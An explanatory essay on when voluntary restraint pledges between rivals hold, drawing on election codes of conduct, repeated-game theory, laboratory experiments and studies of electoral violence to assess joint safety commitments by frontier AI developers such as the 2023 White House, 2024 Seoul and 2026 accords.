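# When voluntary restraint pledges between rivals hold: evidence from political parties and what it implies for frontier AI developers

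## What a restraint pledge between rivals is, and how to tell whether it held

A restraint pledge is a public promise that competitors make to each other not to use a tactic that would help whoever used it alone. Political parties have made such promises for decades, mostly about violence, abuse, money and deception in election campaigns. Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence have also made joint promises about testing and safeguards.

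Political parties and AI developers face the same problem, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each rival would rather see everyone hold back than see everyone escalate. But each does better still by escalating while the others hold back, and nobody wants to be the only one holding back. Even a party leader who dislikes smear campaigns may run one because they reasonably guess that the other side is about to.

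Suppose two parties in a town tear down each other's campaign posters at night. Both waste money on reprinting and would like to stop, but a party that stops alone still loses its own posters while the other side's stay up. So the two leaders sign a pledge to leave each other's posters alone, which makes their parties *signatories*. A third party that competes in the town but hasn't signed is an *outsider*, and it can go on tearing posters down. If a signatory's volunteers tear down the other's posters again, openly or in secret, that is *defection*. The retired judge whom both leaders have asked to look into complaints is the *monitor*. *Enforcement* is any harm that a signatory suffers for breaking the pledge, such as a fine, a bad headline, or the other side tearing down its posters the next night.

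Real parties do worry about defaced posters. *Dialogues on Voluntary Codes of Conduct for Political Parties in Elections* (Monney, Valladares Molleda and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a tally sheet from Tunisia on which facilitators counted the problems that parties wanted a pledge to address. Defaced posters got 27 marks, behind only violence (37) and hate speech (35).

### Four kinds of party code

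A restraint pledge that parties or candidates write down for an election is usually called a code of conduct, though some countries call it a "charter" or "pact". Codes differ mainly in who writes them and who can punish a breach.

Rivals can negotiate a pledge entirely among themselves, as two candidates for the US Senate did in Massachusetts in 2012, but more often a neutral body brokers the deal. In Peru in 2001, after a long period of authoritarian rule, a civil society organisation called Transparencia invited the parties to negotiate. An election authority can also run a code without giving it legal force. *On the Code of Conduct for Political Parties* (Bzhalava, 2020) reports that Georgia's Central Election Commission developed voluntary ethical norms with the participating parties for the 2020 parliamentary elections. Finally, legislators can write a code into law. The ACE Project,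 an online encyclopaedia of elections, gives the example of South Africa's 1995 code, which bound every party and candidate that applied to take part in the election, whether or not they liked its terms.

The boundaries are not tidy. The parties that agreed a code in Sierra Leone before the 1996 elections apparently expected parliament to enact it, according to International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for Political Parties Campaigning in Democratic Elections* (1999), and that never happened. (International IDEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm that supports democratic elections.)

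A code with legal force covers everyone who competes, and the authorities can fine or deregister a party or send people to prison. A voluntary code is a kind of contract that covers only those who signed it and that no court will enforce. The worst consequence of a breach is usually public exposure and the damage it does to a party's reputation.

A voluntary pledge is a weaker instrument than a law, but rivals may have reasons to prefer it. International IDEA's main argument is that parties are more likely to honour a commitment they entered freely, particularly in a first democratic election, when voters and parties may not trust laws made by the old regime. Parties can also promise each other to give up things that a law could not easily forbid because constitutions protect them, such as certain kinds of speech. The ACE Project counts this restraint in using one's own rights among the more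 valuable parts of a code. Monney and colleagues add that where courts are slow and investigators weak, exposure may deter better than a formal penalty, though they concede that it does little to a party that has no reputation for decency to lose.

### What the codes contain

International IDEA built its 1999 model code from eighteen existing codes in fifteen countries, so it gives a fair picture of what such codes usually contain. Signatories promise not to threaten or attack opponents, bring weapons to rallies, bribe voters, or campaign with state resources. They also promise to let rivals hold meetings and put up posters, to accept a certified result, and to take any grievance to the body responsible for disputes. Some clauses concern the code itself, requiring party leaders to order their own people in writing to obey it and barring everyone from making frivolous complaints for campaign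 advantage.

National codes also add promises specific to local politics. In Myanmar in 2015, the parties agreed not to accuse each other of apostasy or treason. In 2014, Tunisia's parties promised to consult each other after any terrorist attack or political assassination during the campaign, and not to exploit it. The Tunisian promise is a very clear example of a restraint pledge, because the temptation to exploit an attack would be greatest for whichever party spoke first.

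The 2017 guide by Monney and colleagues recommends that parties drafting a code first settle who must obey it, where, for how long and for what purpose. They should then ask whether each proposed commitment affirms an ethical value, is lawful and can be checked. A promise not to destroy posters meets all three criteria. A promise to "show humility, dignity, goodwill and good faith" cannot be checked, though the guide's editors would still allow it as a signal of intent.

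A party's responsibility for its supporters is harder to define, because people who hold no party office do much of the damage in a campaign. International IDEA says a party should control its supporters, and answer for their breaches, as far as local circumstances make that reasonable. That qualification leaves a lot of room for a leader who wants to benefit from a breach without ordering it.

Someone then has to monitor whether the signatories keep the pledge. They can form their own committee, give the task to an independent body, or combine the two. Peru's parties, with support from the election authority, set up a Tribunal of Honour for the 2016 election. When journalists alleged that a presidential candidate had plagiarised parts of his doctoral thesis, the tribunal heard him in private and then publicly declared him unsuitable for office, but it had no power to remove him from the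 ballot. In Tunisia the signatories met every two weeks during the campaign. Their follow-up committee could denounce a party by name, but it settled every problem by mediation and never used that power. Monney and colleagues count this as a success, and it may well have been one, but outsiders cannot easily tell a committee that settles serious breaches in private from one that is reluctant to name anybody. The editors themselves identify unwillingness to criticise or punish one's own side as the chief weakness of self-monitoring.

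These guides come from practitioners who help parties negotiate codes. Their central recommendation is that parties should write the text themselves because they will then feel bound by it. This is plausible and draws on long experience, but it isn't based on a comparison of codes that parties wrote with codes they were given.

### The promises of AI developers

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models: systems that write text and software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and a company that holds back a model for two months of extra safety tests gives its rivals two months to get ahead. It is the poster problem with much larger stakes. Governments have brought these companies together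 for three main sets of joint promises:

- July 2023, White House commitments: seven US companies promise to test models before release, protect them from theft and mark AI-made content; eight more join in September.
- May 2024, Seoul commitments: sixteen companies from several continents promise to publish safety frameworks, policies on which risks would be intolerable and what they would do about them.
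- 29 September 2026, White House accord: six US companies sign a one-page promise of internal controls and outside audits.

The first seven companies to sign the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the privacy organisation EPIC (*White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The six signatories in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. President Trump published their promise as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were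 original signatories in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 and 2024 but are not among the six. Mistral from France and Zhipu from China were on the 2024 Seoul list but are not part of the accord.

Of the four kinds of party code, the brokered kind comes closest to these promises. The brokers differ, though, because a government can try to pass a law if companies refuse to sign, and Transparencia had no such power over Peru's parties. The White House's September 2023 announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, described the commitments as a bridge to government action. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the 2026 accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", also mentions future laws or regulations. A company that signs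 under those conditions is making a promise to its rivals and also arguing to the government that a statute is unnecessary. The wish to avoid a statute can be enough to make a company sign even when it has little interest in a promise to its rivals.

### Three senses of "held"

People who say that a pledge held may mean one of three things. The pledge was *kept* if the signatories did what they had promised. It was *lasting* if it survived the next election or change of leadership without anyone withdrawing. It was *effective* if behaviour differed from what it would have been without the pledge. Scholars of international treaties similarly distinguish compliance from effectiveness, as in Raustiala's (2000) *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*.

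In the town with the posters, each party normally loses 400 of them in a campaign. The two leaders, wary of promising too much, agree to leave posters alone on polling day, when nobody touches them anyway. Both parties keep the promise, so the judge reports perfect compliance, but each party still loses its usual 400 posters.

Now suppose they had promised to leave posters alone for the whole campaign. Most volunteers obey, but in one rough district the younger supporters ignore their leaders, and each party loses 60 posters there. The judge reports 120 breaches and the local paper calls the pledge a sham, even though losses have fallen by 85 per cent.

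Even that figure can mislead, because it compares this campaign with the last one. To measure the pledge's effect, we would need to know how many posters would have come down this time without it, and nobody can observe that. If both parties had recently moved most of their advertising online, their volunteers might have lost interest in posters anyway. The volunteers may also have switched from removing posters to spray-painting them, in which case the pledge changed the tactic but did little to reduce the harm.

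Peru's election codes show that it can be hard to tell whether a pledge lasted. The parties negotiated a code for the general elections of 2001, 2006, 2011 and 2016, with different commitments and monitoring each time. These could count as one lasting pledge or four short ones. In the 2011 code, candidates promised to disclose their income and assets. Four years later, the legislature made disclosure compulsory for anyone registering as a candidate. The law made the voluntary promise unnecessary, but it would be odd to say that the promise had failed.

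### What rivals choose to sign

Compliance is by far the easiest of the three to measure, so it is what most reports on pledges contain. It is also the most open to distortion, because parties that plan to use dirty tactics can decline to sign, and in a voluntary code those that do sign can narrow the wording until it covers only what they already planned to do.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) is the classic statement of this problem. Other scholars had found that states generally comply with international agreements, with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters less than good management. Downs and colleagues largely accepted the findings but rejected the conclusion. They argued that states often comply because the treaties they write require little more than they would have done anyway. The same reasoning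 applies to any pledge whose makers help write its terms.

This can happen without bad faith. Facilitators who follow the guidance on party codes seek consensus among all signatories and commitments that are realistic and easy to check. Each of these qualities makes the parties more likely to keep the code, but seeking consensus also tends to reduce what the code demands to the least that the most reluctant party will accept. Monney and colleagues note that parties that cannot agree on a specific commitment may settle for a more general one. On the Tunisian tally sheet, corruption got five marks and vote buying two. The counts could mean either that these were minor problems in Tunisia or that few parties cared to raise them.

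The same doubt applied to the AI companies' promises from the start. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the companies may already have been following most of the 2023 commitments. JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* reported that industry leaders had made much the same observation. One of the eight commitments the White House listed that September, to develop and deploy advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges, does not seem to require a company to give up anything.

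The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains a more demanding pledge. Companies undertake not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. A developer that honoured this during a race could lose a great deal. But each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and the signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly, so a company could comply fully without ever holding back a model it wanted to release.

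Selection can also make pledges look worse than they are. International IDEA observed that every code it had reviewed dated from a time when the country's democracy faced serious challenges. Parties rarely negotiate a ban on weapons at rallies unless people have been carrying them. Someone who compares elections with and without codes may therefore find more violence in those with codes, and wrongly conclude that codes do nothing or even cause harm. A fairer test would be to compare elections that looked equally dangerous beforehand, or to check whether signatories kept promises they had an evident reason to break.

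## What game theory predicts and what laboratory experiments find

A signatory's incentive to break its promise depends on how much it values each outcome. Game theorists represent these values as numbers and work out what a self-interested player would do. T (temptation) is the payoff for breaching while the other side holds back, R (reward) is the payoff for mutual restraint, P (punishment) is the payoff for mutual breach, and S (the "sucker's payoff") is the payoff for holding back alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. The examples below use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

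For the two parties in the town with the posters, one week of the campaign then looks like this, with party A's payoff first and party B's second:

| | B leaves posters alone | B tears posters down |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves posters alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A tears posters down** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the contest lasts only this one week. If B holds back, A gets 5 by tearing posters down and 3 by leaving them up. If B doesn't hold back, A gets 1 by tearing them down and 0 by leaving them up. So A does better by tearing posters down whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Signing a pledge alone changes none of the numbers in the table, so a purely self-interested party would sign the pledge and then break it.

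### Restraint out of fear of retaliation

If the contest repeats every week with no fixed end, each party can leave the other's posters alone until the other breaches, then tear them down every week from then on. Game theorists call this strategy Grim. A party considering a breach must weigh a gain this week against worse weeks later. The weight it puts on next week's payoff relative to this week's is called δ (delta). If δ is 0.9, a payoff next week counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff now, and a payoff in two weeks counts for 81 per cent. A party has a low δ if it is impatient or doubts there will be a next week.

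Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A breach brings 5 this week and 1 in every later week, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as a breach when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The general condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The numerator is what a party gains from one breach, and the denominator is that gain plus what it then loses every week because restraint has collapsed.

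When this condition is met, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing its strategy alone. But tearing down posters every week is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. The theory gives no reason to expect the better outcome, so researchers have run laboratory experiments to see what players do.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools the raw data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In these experiments, two people play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and after each round a random draw decides whether they play another. The probability of another round corresponds to δ. When the game ends, the players get new partners and start again.

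The condition on δ predicts the direction of the results well. By their seventh game, 14 per cent of players opened with restraint where δ was too low to support it, against 49 per cent where it was high enough. About half therefore still breached in the first round even when mutual restraint was sustainable. An equation that Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted to the data predicts that, with the payoffs used here, about 43 per cent of players in their fifteenth game open with restraint when δ is 0.5, 64 per cent when it is 0.75 and 75 per cent when it is 0.9. A party leader whose δ was well above the textbook threshold would still run a sizeable risk of facing a rival who breaches at once.

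### When each side would comply if the other did

One likely reason for the breaches is that players don't trust each other to comply at the start. The *assurance game*, in which each side prefers to comply only if the other does, isolates this problem. Suppose that tearing down posters keeps volunteers up all night and embarrasses the party, so that T falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. A party that expects its rival to hold back now gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 by breaching. A party that expects its rival to breach still does better to breach.

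In an assurance game, a pledge can work without threats, just by making each side more confident that the other will hold back. With these payoffs, a party should hold back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will. If two leaders each put that chance at 40 per cent, they will compete with posters, although both would rather not. If a signing ceremony raises the figure to 60 per cent, they will stop. A party needs to be more confident if holding back alone would hurt it more. If S were −3 instead of 0, it would need to be 80 per cent sure.

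People can disagree about which of the two games a real contest resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race to build advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing isn't in a racer's own interest.

As Dal Bó and Fréchette point out, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a high enough δ is itself a kind of coordination game, because opening with restraint is worthwhile only if the other side is likely to do the same. They measure how confident a player must be that the partner plays Grim, assuming the only alternative is constant breach. With the payoffs used here, the player must be certain when δ is exactly 0.5, but a 50% chance is enough at 0.6 and a 20% chance at 0.75.

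This confidence threshold predicts behaviour better than the condition on δ does. Where an even chance of meeting Grim was enough to justify restraint, 63 per cent of players opened their fifteenth game with it, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. The condition on δ leaves out the loss from lone restraint, which seems to matter a great deal. In one experiment with a δ of 0.875, 86 per cent of players opened with restraint. Only about a third did in another experiment with the same δ, where the temptation was slightly larger and the loss from lone restraint was roughly ten times as large, although that group had just 20 members.

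Players also learn from previous partners. Someone whose last partner had opened with restraint was 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game that way, usually with a different person. So even in a true prisoner's dilemma, a pledge may help by making each side more confident that the other will open with restraint, if the contest lasts long enough for retaliation to matter.

### Hidden breaches and false alarms

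The condition on δ applies only if the victim discovers a breach within the week. If the breach stays hidden for k weeks, the defector collects 5 in each of those weeks before retaliation reduces the weekly payoff to 1. The same algebra gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, so the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. With k = 1, this is the old threshold. With k = 4, δ must be at least 0.84, and with k = 12, at least 0.94. Slow detection therefore makes a pledge much harder to sustain, even if the victim eventually discovers every breach and always retaliates.

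*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of AI firms that agree to limit their pace. In the model, rivals see a firm's new capabilities only after a lag. A longer lag makes breaking the agreement more attractive, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before anyone can respond.

A victim usually notices the loss, since it receives 0 instead of 3, but finding the cause is often harder. If a party finds forty of its posters on the ground in the morning, the other party may have torn them down, or the wind may have blown them down.

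Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in cartels, where firms agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price might mean that someone has cheated or that customers are buying less. In their model, the firms limit output as long as the price stays above a set level. If it drops below, they all compete for a fixed period and then return to the agreement.

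Under this arrangement, price wars break out whenever demand slumps, even though no firm cheats and every firm knows that. If the firms forgave low prices that they attributed to bad luck, cheating would go unpunished and soon become worthwhile.

Suppose, in the poster example, that δ is 0.9, wind causes a false alarm in one week out of ten, and a real raid triggers an alarm eight times out of ten. Two weeks of mutual retaliation after each alarm is just enough to make a raid unprofitable, and the parties average about 2.7 a week instead of the 3 they would get without false alarms. If false alarms come in three weeks out of ten, the parties need eight weeks of retaliation after each alarm, and their average drops to about 1.8. A judge who could reliably tell wind from vandalism would help both parties more than any threat of harsher retaliation.

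Experiments suggest that people cope with noise better than this calculation might imply. In one study that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, the software reversed each player's choice with a probability of one in eight, and the players saw only the resulting choices. They opened with restraint about as often as expected in a game without noise, or more often. They also became more patient, with strategies that overlook a first bad signal, or that return to restraint after a period of retaliation, accounting for 74 per cent of the data with noise, compared with 47 per cent without it.

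Players cooperated less in other experiments. In one, they saw only an imprecise measure of each other's conduct, and the less precise it was, the less restraint they showed. In another, partners on a joint project learned only whether it had succeeded, and many pairs who cooperated at first had stopped by the final round. What the players can see probably matters. A signal about a particular player lets the other side respond to that player, whereas a failed project leaves each partner unsure whether the other cooperated.

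### When there is no next round

Retaliation deters a party only if it expects the contest to last long enough for its rival to retaliate. Suppose both parties know that the contest ends on polling day, in week ten. In week ten, neither has to fear retaliation the following week, so both tear posters down. Both can predict this in week nine and know that holding back won't prevent it, so they breach the pledge that week too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so neither party keeps the pledge even in week one.

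Real players behave differently near a known end, but they don't reason all the way back from it. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds to open-ended ones of the same expected length, and found more cooperation in the open-ended games. A later analysis of many fixed-length experiments found that cooperation in the last round always fell close to zero. Results from related games are less uniform. In one experiment where players contributed to a common fund, a known end didn't change average contributions, but it did make them fall more steeply between the first and last rounds.

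A campaign has a known last day, so the threat of retaliation within the campaign is weakest in its final week. Most parties will meet again at the next election, and that can still restrain them. A leader who is about to retire, or a party that expects to dissolve, has less reason to care about the next election.

A breach that might win the whole contest causes a similar problem. Let w be the chance that a first breach wins outright, after which the winner collects 5 every week and the loser can no longer retaliate. Restraint now requires δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − w). If w is one in four, δ must be at least two thirds. If w is one half or more, no δ below 1 is enough, so even an extremely patient party would breach. In an established democracy, the losing party normally competes again, which keeps w low. A party that could use its victory to ban its rivals or rewrite the election rules has a much stronger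 incentive to breach.

### Penalties, and who agrees them

The signatories can change this week's payoffs instead of relying on future weeks. Suppose a party caught in a breach loses F, and the monitor catches a breach with probability q, so the expected penalty is qF. If the other side is holding back, restraint is better when 3 is greater than 5 − qF, so qF must exceed 2, which is T − R. If the other side is breaching, restraint is better when 0 is greater than 1 − qF, so qF must exceed 1, which is P − S. Restraint is better whatever the other side does if qF exceeds the larger of these thresholds, which here is 2. If the monitor catches half of all breaches, F must be more than 4, twice the gain from breaching while the other side holds back. If it catches one in ten, F must be more than 20.

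A penalty of this size works even in a single round between rivals who don't trust each other, provided the defector actually pays it. This makes it attractive for the last week of a campaign, and the two Massachusetts candidates adopted a version of it in 2012.

Smaller penalties can help too. If qF is only 1 and the defector is penalized once before the pledge collapses, the δ needed for restraint falls from one half to one third. An intermediate penalty can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If lone restraint were worth −3, an expected penalty of 3 would deter a party from breaching against a rival that holds back, but not against one that breaches. The pledge would then depend again on each party's confidence that the other will hold back.

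Political theorists have often assumed that an outside authority must impose the penalty. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people can manage without one. Their participants shared a resource, as fishers share a fishing ground, and each had an incentive to take too much. Some groups could talk and make agreements (the "covenants" of the title), either once or repeatedly, but couldn't enforce them. In other groups, members couldn't talk but could repeatedly punish each other (the "sword"). A third set of groups talked once and could then punish repeatedly.

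Ostrom and colleagues concluded that people can often make credible commitments to each other without an external enforcer. Communication had a surprisingly large effect in this line of research. Mestelman et al. (2014) report in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* that groups able to communicate quickly reached nearly 100 per cent of the best possible return from the resource when each player had little capacity to exploit it, but only about 60 per cent when players had more capacity. This fits the theory, since a single greedy player with more capacity can do more damage, which gives the others more to fear.

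Janssen, Lee and Tyson note that standard economic theory predicts no effect from either talk or punishment. Unenforceable words don't change anyone's payoffs, and punishing somebody costs the punisher money. Researchers have nonetheless found that both have effects in many laboratory settings. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talk did more good than punishment in a later experiment on shared resources by a team that included Ostrom.

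One explanation is that talk lets people agree on what counts as a breach. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* argues that the ability to punish others isn't an institution until shared rules guide its use. A player who loses money without warning may take it as an attack, even if the punisher meant to enforce a norm. Similarly, if a political party retaliates for something its rival never agreed to give up, the rival may take that as an attack.

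### Keeping a promise for its own sake

The theory so far doesn't explain why unenforceable talk would work in a single encounter. People may simply dislike breaking their word. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) set out to separate this motive from the related wish not to disappoint someone who is counting on you.

Pairs of students in Jena exchanged short messages by computer before a random draw chose one of them to decide how to split some money. The chooser could take 14 euros and leave the partner nothing, or take 10 euros and give the partner a five-in-six chance of 12. No two students were paired twice, and nobody could punish anyone. In preliminary sessions, 51 per cent of choosers took the generous option when they couldn't exchange messages, and 74 per cent did when they could. Most used their messages to promise generosity.

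In the main experiment, with 192 students, half of the choosers got a new partner after the messages. These choosers knew about the switch and could read the earlier messages, but their new partners didn't know. The new partners had usually received a promise from another student, so they often expected the chooser to be generous.

Choosers who had made a promise to their current partner were generous 73 per cent of the time. Choosers who had made a promise to one partner, and were then switched to another who was relying on someone else's promise, were generous 54 per cent of the time. That is about the same as the 52 per cent among choosers who had promised nothing and kept their original partner. Yet choosers in both promise groups thought their partners expected about the same of them. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word, beyond any concern for other people's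 expectations.

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, later argued that the messages amounted to informal agreements between two people, so the experiment doesn't test one-sided promises. This makes the result more relevant to restraint pledges, which are also informal mutual agreements. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation*, identified three motives for keeping promises, including a sense of duty that doesn't depend on what the other person expects.

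If this carries over to politics, a change of leadership is a serious threat to a pledge. A new party leader is in much the same position as a student switched to a new partner, because rivals expect restraint on the basis of a promise someone else made. Asking each new leader to sign again takes little effort and might restore some of the effect. Still, 27 per cent of the students broke a promise for an extra 4 euros minutes after making it, so a sense of honour alone gives a pledge little protection.

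### A race in which information can hurt

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found a case in which better information does harm, although it has so far appeared to help restraint. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.

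A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on the enmity between them, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. When e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and when µ is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners. The teams race once and promise each other nothing, and each chooses its best response to what it expects from the others.

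Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams know nothing about capabilities, know only their own, or know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for three example races:

| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
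| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Each of these races is safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak tries to make up for it by cutting safety. When teams know everyone's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters, and the leader can be careful only if its lead is comfortable. The last column contains an exception to the general pattern. There, enmity is low and cutting corners is very effective, and it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

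*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum risk. As the title indicates, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. This resembles the model's prediction that the weakest teams take the fewest precautions when teams know only their own capability.

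The information in this model is about how capable rivals are, whereas a monitor of a safety pledge checks what precautions they are taking, so the result does not show that monitoring a pledge is dangerous. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a new reason to cut corners, but it has less reason to do so if it also learns that the rival has kept its safeguards in place. That reassurance cannot arise in the model, because the teams choose their safety levels without seeing each other's and never play again.

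Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to move away from the dangerous equilibrium, but warn that secrecy can undermine the trust such agreements need. An inspector who examines a team's safeguards will probably also learn much about its capabilities. Under the model, the inspector has a reason to publish a verdict on the safeguards but keep what they learn about capabilities private.

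### What students and small stakes cannot show

The students in Jena could gain 4 euros by breaking a promise, while a party leader may gain control of a government. Those higher stakes could lead to more breaches in politics. But the students were anonymous and would never meet again, whereas a politician who breaks a public promise has a career and a reputation to lose. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences matters more.

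The use of students as subjects may not be a serious problem. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that gender, economics training, risk aversion or patience affects cooperation in repeated games where restraint can be an equilibrium. Some researchers have also recruited people with experience of the problem being studied. The participants in *Analyzing group communication dynamics and content in a common-pool resource experiment* were familiar with managing a watershed in their own communities. But *Learning from regulatory failure* describes using students in such experiments as a way to study naive individuals, which campaign managers generally are not.

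A more serious difficulty is that, in the laboratory, the prospect of future rounds strongly affects only players who have experience of the game. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated the share of players who open with restraint as the chance of another round rises from about 10 to about 90 per cent. In players' first game, that share rises only from 49 to 62 per cent. By the fifteenth game, it rises from 20 to 81 per cent. Laboratory players can repeat the same game many times in an afternoon, but a party leader might negotiate two or three codes of conduct in a whole career. On this evidence, first-time signatories may respond only weakly to the threat of future retaliation, and a code's early years may be a poor guide to how it will work later.

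A student also decides alone, whereas a party acts through thousands of people, many of whom made no promise themselves and may not feel bound by their leader's. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs, announces the odds of another round and defines what counts as a breach. Real rivals argue about all three, and each benefits from calling its own conduct fair and the other side's a violation.

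## What cross-country studies and expert surveys say about party codes of conduct

Parties mostly negotiate codes of conduct when they expect trouble, so which countries have codes is not random. In an experiment, by contrast, the experimenter can randomly choose which groups get to talk and make agreements.

### Codes go where the danger is

Suppose there are 200 elections, 100 dangerous and 100 calm. Without a code, a dangerous election has 20 violent attacks and a calm one has 2. Suppose also that a code always prevents a quarter of the attacks, and that parties sign codes in 80 of the dangerous elections but only 10 of the calm ones.

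| | Elections with a code | Attacks in each | Elections without a code | Attacks in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 80 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| **Calm** | 10 | 1.5 | 90 | 2 |
| **All (average)** | 90 | 13.5 | 110 | 5.3 |

The bottom row shows more than twice as much violence where parties had signed a code, even though every code worked.

Researchers who study civil conflict have the same problem. Mueller and Rauh (2023), in *Building Bridges to Peace*, note that violence often follows power-sharing agreements because leaders make them when violence is already high. They therefore compare how violence changed with and without an agreement in cases that had faced similar risks beforehand.

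Other biases can make a useless code look effective. Leaders willing to sign may already have decided to campaign peacefully. And if parties adopt a code after an exceptionally violent election, the next one will probably be calmer with or without the code, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the code's effect.

### UN programmes in 99 elections

In *Electoral violence prevention*, Birch and Muchlinski (2018) tried to correct for the first of these biases. They began with all national elections for a lower chamber or an executive between 2003 and 2015, in independent states with more than a million people. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which provides more electoral assistance than any other multinational body, helped with 99 of them, or about 15 per cent.

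Coders then read UNDP's project documents and recorded two kinds of work. In 46 elections, UNDP did "capacity building", training election officials, police, parties or civil society groups. In 26, it did "attitude-transforming" work, a category that covers peace messages to the public, dialogue, mediation, and pacts between parties such as peace pledges and codes of conduct.

To measure violence, Birch and Muchlinski used two main sources. V-Dem, a project that rates political conditions around the world, supplied a four-point scale for violence and intimidation by the government and its allies, and a five-point scale for violence by everyone else. The other source was a count of physical attacks during the ten months around each election. The top category on V-Dem's government scale describes repression so severe that the whole campaign was quiet, and Birch and Muchlinski recoded it as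 no violence. That makes sense for a measure of open violence, but it means that an election kept quiet by government repression gets the same score as a peaceful one.

They first estimated which elections were likely to get UNDP help, and found that countries with weaker electoral authorities got more of it. They then estimated how each kind of UNDP help related to violence, controlling for that selection and for electoral fraud, corruption, ethnic exclusion, region, type of election and earlier violence.

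Elections with attitude-transforming work scored 0.86 points lower on the four-point scale of state violence and had, on average, 0.66 fewer attacks by state forces. Training was associated with 1.26 fewer attacks by non-state groups, and attitude-transforming work with slightly more, though the second result only just reached statistical significance. The V-Dem ratings confirmed neither result for non-state groups, but Birch and Muchlinski take the increase as a hint that attitude-transforming work may sometimes backfire. They found no statistically significant effects with a cruder measure that records only whether an election had significant violence.

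They suggest that a public commitment may bind a government morally and make the opposition less afraid of the election. They also suggest that negotiations let leaders strike private deals, some of which co-opt the opposition. Such deals could reduce violence even if the pledge itself restrained no one.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of codes, because it pools them with everything else in the category. Suppose 10 of the 26 elections had a code and the other 16 had only peace messages and mediation. An average of 0.66 fewer attacks could mean that each code prevented about 1.7 attacks and the other work did nothing, or equally that the codes did nothing and the other work prevented about 1.1 attacks per election. We can also learn little from the result about codes that parties negotiated without UNDP, since the coders worked from UNDP's documents.

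The correction for selection is also incomplete, because it addresses why some elections got UNDP help but not why 26 of them got attitude-transforming work. If UNDP offered mediation mainly where leaders already seemed willing to talk, the estimate would be too favourable.

### Separate tests of prevention tools

The US Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded to study and prevent conflict, has evaluated prevention tools one at a time. This avoids the problem of pooling different tools together, but neither of the two studies described here covered codes of conduct.

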